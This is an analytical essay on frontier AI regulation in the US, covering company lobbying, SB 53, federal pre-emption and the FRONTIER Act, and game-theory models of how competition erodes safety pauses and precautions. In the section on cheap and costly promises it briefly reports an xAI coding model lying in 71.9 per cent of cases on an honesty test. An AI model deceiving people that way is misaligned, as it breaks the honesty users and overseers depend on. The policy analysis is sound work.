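OpenAI has changed its position on regulation several times. In 2023, it called for governments to license powerful models. In 2024, it opposed SB 1047, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. In 2025, it asked California to treat developers that had signed the EU Code as complying with state rules, and asked the White House for relief from state laws. By late 2026, after its own accidents, it wanted limits that would apply to all frontier developers.

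Anthropic has been friendlier to regulation. It cautiously supported SB 1047 after legislators amended the bill, and it opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists Anthropic as a supporter of SB 53 and no other frontier developer on either side. The opposition came from trade groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while three others, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), opposed it unless it was amended. The CCIA's members include Google, Meta and Amazon, so companies can resist a law through an association without opposing it in their own names.

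The two camps also spend on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light national rules, announced more than $100 million in funding in 2025 from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It targeted the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

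### Federal pre-emption

A federal law could pre-empt, or replace, all these state rules. The industry's main argument for pre-emption is that fifty sets of rules would be expensive and contradictory. The chief economist of CCIA, a tech trade group, estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions, mainly that companies would adopt AI faster and pay more tax as a result.

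In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the most sweeping proposal, a ten-year ban on state AI laws, from a budget bill. President Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state law, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

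Political pressure can work even without that power. In February 2026, the White House told the majority leader of Utah's Senate that a Republican bill requiring safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable". According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

The most serious federal proposal comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes their first draft, published in June. It would have required large developers to publish frameworks and admit licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies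 build AI models.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety rules in July as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, quotes Trahan's office as saying the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

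Then Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On the 19th, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people better than the federal one. If the federal law required an audit every two years, a state could still require one every year under the new outline, but probably not under the July bill. The outline does not specify who would compare the laws. The comparison could be difficult if a state were stricter about audits but more lenient about incidents.

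Trahan's revision would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, and she had not released the full text. At the start of December, there was still no comprehensive federal law. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced, and President Trump can veto what the Democrats pass.

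### Does codifying company practice help?

The best argument for these laws is that they set a minimum standard. A large developer that delayed its framework as xAI did in 2025 would now violate SB 53. The law also prevents a company from abandoning its framework altogether when competition intensifies, and it applies to new rivals that never signed a pledge.

Critics reply that these rules require little and may keep later laws from requiring more. CSIS calls the measures that most of the rules share "the minimum common denominator", and thinks SB 53 created a "lock-in effect". Once California had settled on disclosure, legislators in New York and Massachusetts quickly rewrote their bills to match. Making company frameworks compulsory also does not improve them if even the best are weak, as SaferAI's grades suggest.

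The evidence for this lock-in is mixed. Illinois adopted compulsory audits after California had rejected them, and the federal draft included audits too. From 2027, a California agency must also recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. Whether weak practice becomes permanent therefore depends heavily on pre-emption. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have prevented any state from requiring audits as Illinois did. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose bill the White House opposed, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

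Others argue that regulation favours large firms, which can afford lawyers and auditors. Matt Schruers, the head of the CCIA, told the same panel that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most. That is a reasonable objection to a patchwork of AI laws, but a weak one to SB 53, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most of its duties. Large firms still have an advantage under SB 53 because legislators copied documents these firms had already written. Complying takes them little extra work, while a challenger that grows past the revenue threshold has to build the same system from scratch.

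The revenue threshold also leaves a safety gap, because a small company can build a dangerous model. Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones. The EU can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk and impose the full duties on its developer. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general propose something similar to the legislature, but legislators removed that provision.

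## Competition or missing regulation: which explains the cases

AI developers have been better at publishing documents than at holding back models. Competition explains this difference better than missing regulation does, because for most of the period hardly any law required them to do either. But competition weakens safety only where the law allows it, so the two causes are hard to separate.

### Four explanations at their strongest

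Drug companies also profit from reaching the market first, but they don't generally compete by skimping on safety tests. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that the most likely reason is that regulation, liability law and customers make drug companies lose money on unsafe products. All three pressures seemed weaker for AI. Customers can't judge how likely a neural network is to fail by inspecting it, and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. A company also could not pay for all the damage from a large enough disaster, so it has too little financial reason to guard against one.

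On the missing-regulation account, developers wrote their own rules to fill a gap, and those rules stayed weak because nobody with authority over the companies replaced them with better ones. Gallagher concedes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that there was a reasonable case for letting developers lead, since they understood their systems best and conventional regulation could not keep pace.

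Competition is a different possible explanation for the weakness. Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe a developer that spends less on safety in order to move faster. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens its rivals', which gives them a reason to cut their own spending. The cuts can go on until winning is barely worth it, even if no developer is careless. OpenAI wrote in a summary of their paper that companies may all prefer to release safe systems and still believe they can't, because someone else might reach the market first. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns of a race to the bottom that could happen whether or not anyone intends it.

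A company may also regulate itself to forestall a law. In the model by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, companies voluntarily improve just enough that campaigning for legislation is no longer worthwhile. This explanation can hold even if a law passes. A developer that writes a safety framework first gives legislators a text to copy, and it would have to change little to comply with a law based on that text.

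Amodei describes a race to the top in which competition raises standards because job candidates, customers and journalists reward the more responsible company. If he is right, these rewards partly offset what a company gives up when it makes a safety promise. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to coordinate it. He adds that other companies can adopt safety techniques once someone has published them. A company doesn't have to be the leader to start the process, he says, although leading helps.

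### A pause between two developers

A simple game shows how competition can lead two developers to break a promise both would like to keep. Developers A and B each decide whether to pause work on a dangerous model or continue. Each outcome is scored by how good it is for a developer, all things considered. The scores are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real values.

| | B pauses | B continues |
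|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 1, B gets 10 |
| A continues | A gets 10, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B pauses, A gets 8 by pausing and 10 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 1 by pausing and 4 by continuing. Continuing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. So both continue and get 4 each, although they would have got 8 each if both had paused.

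Now suppose they sign a pact to pause, and a developer that breaks it while its rival keeps it pays a penalty of 4. Cheating then brings 10 − 4 = 6, which is less than the 8 for keeping the pact. But if B cheats, A still gets only 1 by pausing and 4 by continuing. A's best choice depends on p, the chance that B pauses:

- Pausing brings 8p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 7p on average.
- Continuing brings 6p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 2p on average.

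Pausing has the higher expected payoff for A if 1 + 7p > 4 + 2p, which simplifies to p > 0.6, where p is the probability A assigns to B pausing. If A thinks B is 70 per cent likely to pause, it should pause too, but at 50 per cent it should continue. Different payoffs would change the threshold.

Without the penalty, A would continue even if it were certain that B would pause, so trust alone can't produce a joint pause. With the penalty, A may still continue if it can't see what B is doing, because it may put the chance that B will pause below 0.6. Verification can raise that estimate.

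It also determines the expected penalty, E, because a breach that goes unnoticed can't be punished. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, E falls from 4 to 2, and A gets 8 from cheating on a rival that pauses, the same as from keeping the pact. A then has no reason to pause, however much it trusts B. In general, A does better by pausing when p > 3/(1 + E). The White House accord provides for auditors but no penalty. SB 53 does include a penalty, but it doesn't require outside evaluation.

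Askell and colleagues analyse this kind of game in general terms and find five things that make restraint more attractive:

- more confidence that the rival will hold back (p in the example);
- a larger gain from joint restraint (the 8);
- a smaller loss from holding back alone (the 1);
- a smaller gain from taking advantage of a rival's restraint (the 10);
- a worse result if nobody holds back (the 4).

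Askell and colleagues admit that modeling a single decision may overstate how hard cooperation is, because real developers deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose one breach would end all future pauses. By cheating, A gains 2 now and loses 4 in every later round. Even without a penalty, A then comes out ahead by cheating only if it cares less than a third as much about each round as about the one before. But the threat of ending cooperation deters cheating only if A and B can see each other's breaches and later rounds matter to them. The researchers warn that very rapid progress could make the situation more like a single decision.

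### How a race reduces precautions

Developers can also carry on with fewer precautions, an option the game leaves out. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled that choice for any number of teams, n. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, so precautions slow a team down. When μ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners.

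The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so the team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

In the first case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team reduces its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. But the reduction also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which is an average loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so each team chooses that safety level, or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance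 of disaster is 60 per cent.

The formulas for all three levels of knowledge give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Danger usually rises with the number of teams, and it falls when teams are friendlier to each other. When everyone knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. A leader that is barely ahead therefore abandons nearly all its precautions.

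If teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take the biggest risks. Adding teams can then make the race safer, because a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. For example, with μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five.

Armstrong and colleagues found a danger in developers knowing how capable their rivals are, which complicates the case for transparency. Most developers publish tests of their models' abilities, and rivals can use the results to judge how close the race is. Developers publish much less about their precautions, although a pact to pause would depend on that evidence. The finding concerns knowledge of capabilities, so it is no argument against letting outsiders check how careful a developer is being.

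In the model, the first to finish the race decides the outcome for everyone, and there are no customers, courts or regulators. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a race without an end, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead. They also note that later entrants to a market sometimes do better because they can learn from the pioneer's investments. Companies have less reason to cut corners if being first is worth little.

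### Doubts about the race picture

Some critics reject the assumption that competitors always benefit from continuing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in the racer's interest, because it leaves less time for caution, its benefits may be smaller than they look, and it makes opponents more likely to race too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that countries might support a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest.

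In the two-developer game, this criticism amounts to lower payoffs for continuing. Suppose two developers that both continue get 0 each instead of 4. If B continues, A now does better by pausing, which gives it 1. But if B pauses, A still prefers the 10 it gets by continuing to the 8 it gets by pausing. Each developer hopes the other will pause, and the more confident A is that B will, the more A gains by continuing. A joint pause becomes stable only if continuing while the other developer pauses is also worth less than 8, for example because the developer that continues would probably lose control of its own model.

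A company may find this less persuasive than a country would, because a company's financial losses stop at bankruptcy and the public would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe.

Whether companies race also depends on governments. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that in its simulations, companies raced especially when states gave them broad freedom and ignored the risks. Powerful players were also tempted to see AI as a race and neglect shared threats. Players in a simulation have no real money at stake, so this is modest evidence, but it suggests that competition results partly from policy.

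### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Promises that should last | What should happen when a law arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a regulatory gap | Those on subjects that no law covers | Companies move their promises into the legal framework |
| Competition | Those that cost a company little ground | Companies accept duties that bind their rivals too, and avoid binding themselves further |
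| Forestalling regulation | Those that help to keep a law away | Companies lose interest in the promises and try to weaken or replace the law |
| Race to the top | Those that attract staff and customers, which rivals should copy | Leaders keep going further than the law requires |

### Cheap promises lasted and costly ones gave way

Companies have kept disclosing most consistently where disclosure gives rivals little help. Anthropic and OpenAI still publish long system cards, and twelve companies had safety frameworks by 2025. Companies disclose much less about training data and computing power, which could help a rival. No American law required either kind of disclosure for most of these years, so missing regulation can't explain the difference.

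Keeping most of the promises that developers withdrew or stopped mentioning would have put them at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, OpenAI left its offer to help a safety-conscious rival out of its new principles, and Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons. Anthropic kept its safeguards against biological weapons, which it could maintain even if its competitors did not do the same.

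In July 2024, before much of this happened, the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht wrote, in a passage Gallagher quotes, that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that the investors and computing companies behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced returns. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, later told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The prediction is better evidence than Kaplan's explanation, because a company that has just withdrawn a promise has an obvious reason to blame its rivals.

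Gallagher gives two further examples of companies not keeping their promises once a product was ready. In one, xAI released a coding model in August 2025 that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on its honesty test, a week after the company had set a limit of half of all cases. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models.

In February 2026, Google released a new version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, up from 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance, but at first said the older model's evaluations applied. It later said it had run additional evaluations.

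The frameworks also show the influence of rivals. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that several developers measure their risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards collectively. It also found commitments that had weakened without clear justification. If developers were only filling a gap in the law, they would have little reason to make their safeguards depend on what other companies do.

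Besides the change in competition, the threat of federal regulation receded after President Trump took office in 2025, so developers that had made promises to forestall a law had less reason to keep them. But Anthropic's timing counts against this explanation, because it dropped its pause commitment five months after California enacted SB 53, when other states were considering similar laws. Still, one company's timing can't settle the matter. Rost had a similar difficulty, since six governance arrangements could reveal patterns but not their causes.

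### What changed once laws arrived

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate documents to comply with the new laws and did not put all their voluntary promises into them. Gallagher describes Anthropic's compliance document as much thinner than its voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. If developers had only been waiting for someone else to write the rules, we would expect them to have included their promises in these documents. Competition and the wish to forestall regulation can both explain why they didn't, because a company that binds itself more tightly than the law requires takes on a burden its rivals can avoid.

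The laws did fill some gaps, though. OpenAI didn't restore persuasion to its voluntary framework when Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own, but it covers persuasion in its legal document because the EU Code requires all signatories to do so.

The companies differ more clearly in their lobbying. OpenAI has asked for relief from state laws, and its president has supported a group that favours light rules. Both actions fit an effort to forestall regulation. Amodei, by contrast, wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he adds that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability for the harm it causes. A company that mainly wanted to avoid regulation would be more likely to ask for a national maximum and legal immunity.

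OpenAI's calls in late 2026 for limits on every frontier developer are also hard to explain as an attempt to forestall regulation. They may be an attempt to shape a law that the company now considers likely. The two-developer game would also lead us to expect such calls from a company that has been held back by its own pauses and wants its rivals to be held back too.

### Acts that fit badly

Anthropic's decision in November to postpone training its next model is the hardest case to explain by competition. No incident prompted it. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused general releases of new ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards,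 and that more than 100 others are to follow, including leaders of its capabilities work. A company in a close race would normally assign those people to its next model.

One answer is that a leader can show some restraint without falling behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a comfortable lead makes the leading team more careful. This may explain why Anthropic held back Mythos when it was several months ahead, but it explains what happened in November less well, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

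Another answer is that Anthropic gave up very little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's 14-day wait for each new model to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the driver needs to stop. If six more generations of models separated us from extremely dangerous AI, the waits would add up to only 84 days. Anthropic also presents its measures as experiments, according to Diario TI, so it can end them if they become expensive.

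The race to the top better explains what happened in November, if the company expected its caution to attract staff, customers or public trust. It also fits some other cases. Other developers copied Anthropic's framework, and Altman quickly matched its promise to admit embedded evaluators. But OpenAI did not fully match the practice, giving its evaluators less access than Anthropic gave its own. Weaker practices also spread. OpenAI adopted a competitor clause in 2025, after Anthropic had broadened its own.

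Good practice does not seem to spread readily between companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a developer that adopted the strongest practices already in use would score 75 per cent on risk governance, but the median score was 20 per cent. For risk treatment, the measures companies take to reduce risk, the gap was 33 percentage points.

Amodei's evidence from hiring also comes from his own experience as an employer. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters to applicants. Rivals might still copy the practice, but would probably lose interest once they realised it attracted few people.

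Competition also can't explain why companies under similar pressure behave differently. xAI produced its framework later than others did, and Google announced no training pause in 2026 comparable to OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Leaders' beliefs, pressure from staff and recent accidents probably explain some of these differences.

### Is competition an excuse?

Critics can object that companies choose to race and then use the race to justify what they wanted to do anyway. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an AI arms race is self-fulfilling, because it justifies the behaviour that makes everyone less secure. The paper says the idea persists partly because of technology companies' interests, but that those interests can't fully explain why officials who sincerely want security believe it.

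The objection is strongest for safety measures that need few resources. Competition can explain why a developer won't pause for six months, but it is a poor explanation for weak board oversight or a framework that doesn't say how much risk is too much, because fixing either would take little computing power and few engineers. Yet *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every developer below 25 per cent for defining its risk tolerance. A company might avoid setting a precise limit because critics could hold it to that limit in public or in court, and it would have the same reason to avoid one if it had no rivals.

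Another test is whether a company supports rules that would bind its competitors. A developer that wants to be careful but would fall too far behind by acting alone should welcome such rules. Anthropic does better on this test than OpenAI. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, which made its appeal to competitive pressure less convincing then than it is now. A company may have good reasons to oppose a particular bill, but if it opposes every serious proposal, it can't credibly blame its competitors for its own lack of restraint.

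Askell and colleagues don't believe that companies care only about profit, but they assume it when making the competition argument. They warn that treating companies this way can itself make them behave worse. If every developer assumes that its rivals will cut corners, p falls in the two-developer game, and each has less reason to be careful.

### How a law changes the competition

The pact in the game penalised a developer only for breaking an agreement that its rival kept. Suppose a law instead imposes the penalty of 4 on any developer that continues, whatever the other does. Continuing then brings 6 if the rival pauses and 0 if it continues, while pausing still brings 8 and 1 respectively, so pausing is better in both cases. A doesn't need to trust B, because the law has changed what B will want to do. Any penalty above 3 would have this effect if it were certain to be imposed.

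Competition and the lack of such a law therefore work together to keep developers going. Each developer continues because its rivals may do so too, with no law to deter them. Amodei holds a similar view. According to Diario TI, he says self-regulation is insufficient because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public, and that compliance should be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine.

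A law can also remove the option to continue. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Casar, replying to Amodei's essay, called blog posts "nice" but said laws are better.

Some laws would do little to change the competition. If continuing is worth billions of dollars to a developer, California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation barely affects the payoffs. Antitrust law may even preserve the race by preventing rivals from signing the kind of pact that the game describes. Developers that want a joint pause may therefore face both an antitrust barrier and a lack of safety regulation.

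The difference between competition and missing regulation is clearest across national borders. Suppose the law penalises A for continuing, but B works in a country with no such law. The penalty makes pausing A's best choice, while B continues. A gets 1 and B gets 10, so A is worse off than if neither had paused. Askell and colleagues also warn that AI companies can move to countries with looser rules. The agreement with China that Amodei wants could address this, though Mowshowitz thinks the United States already has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions without waiting for one.
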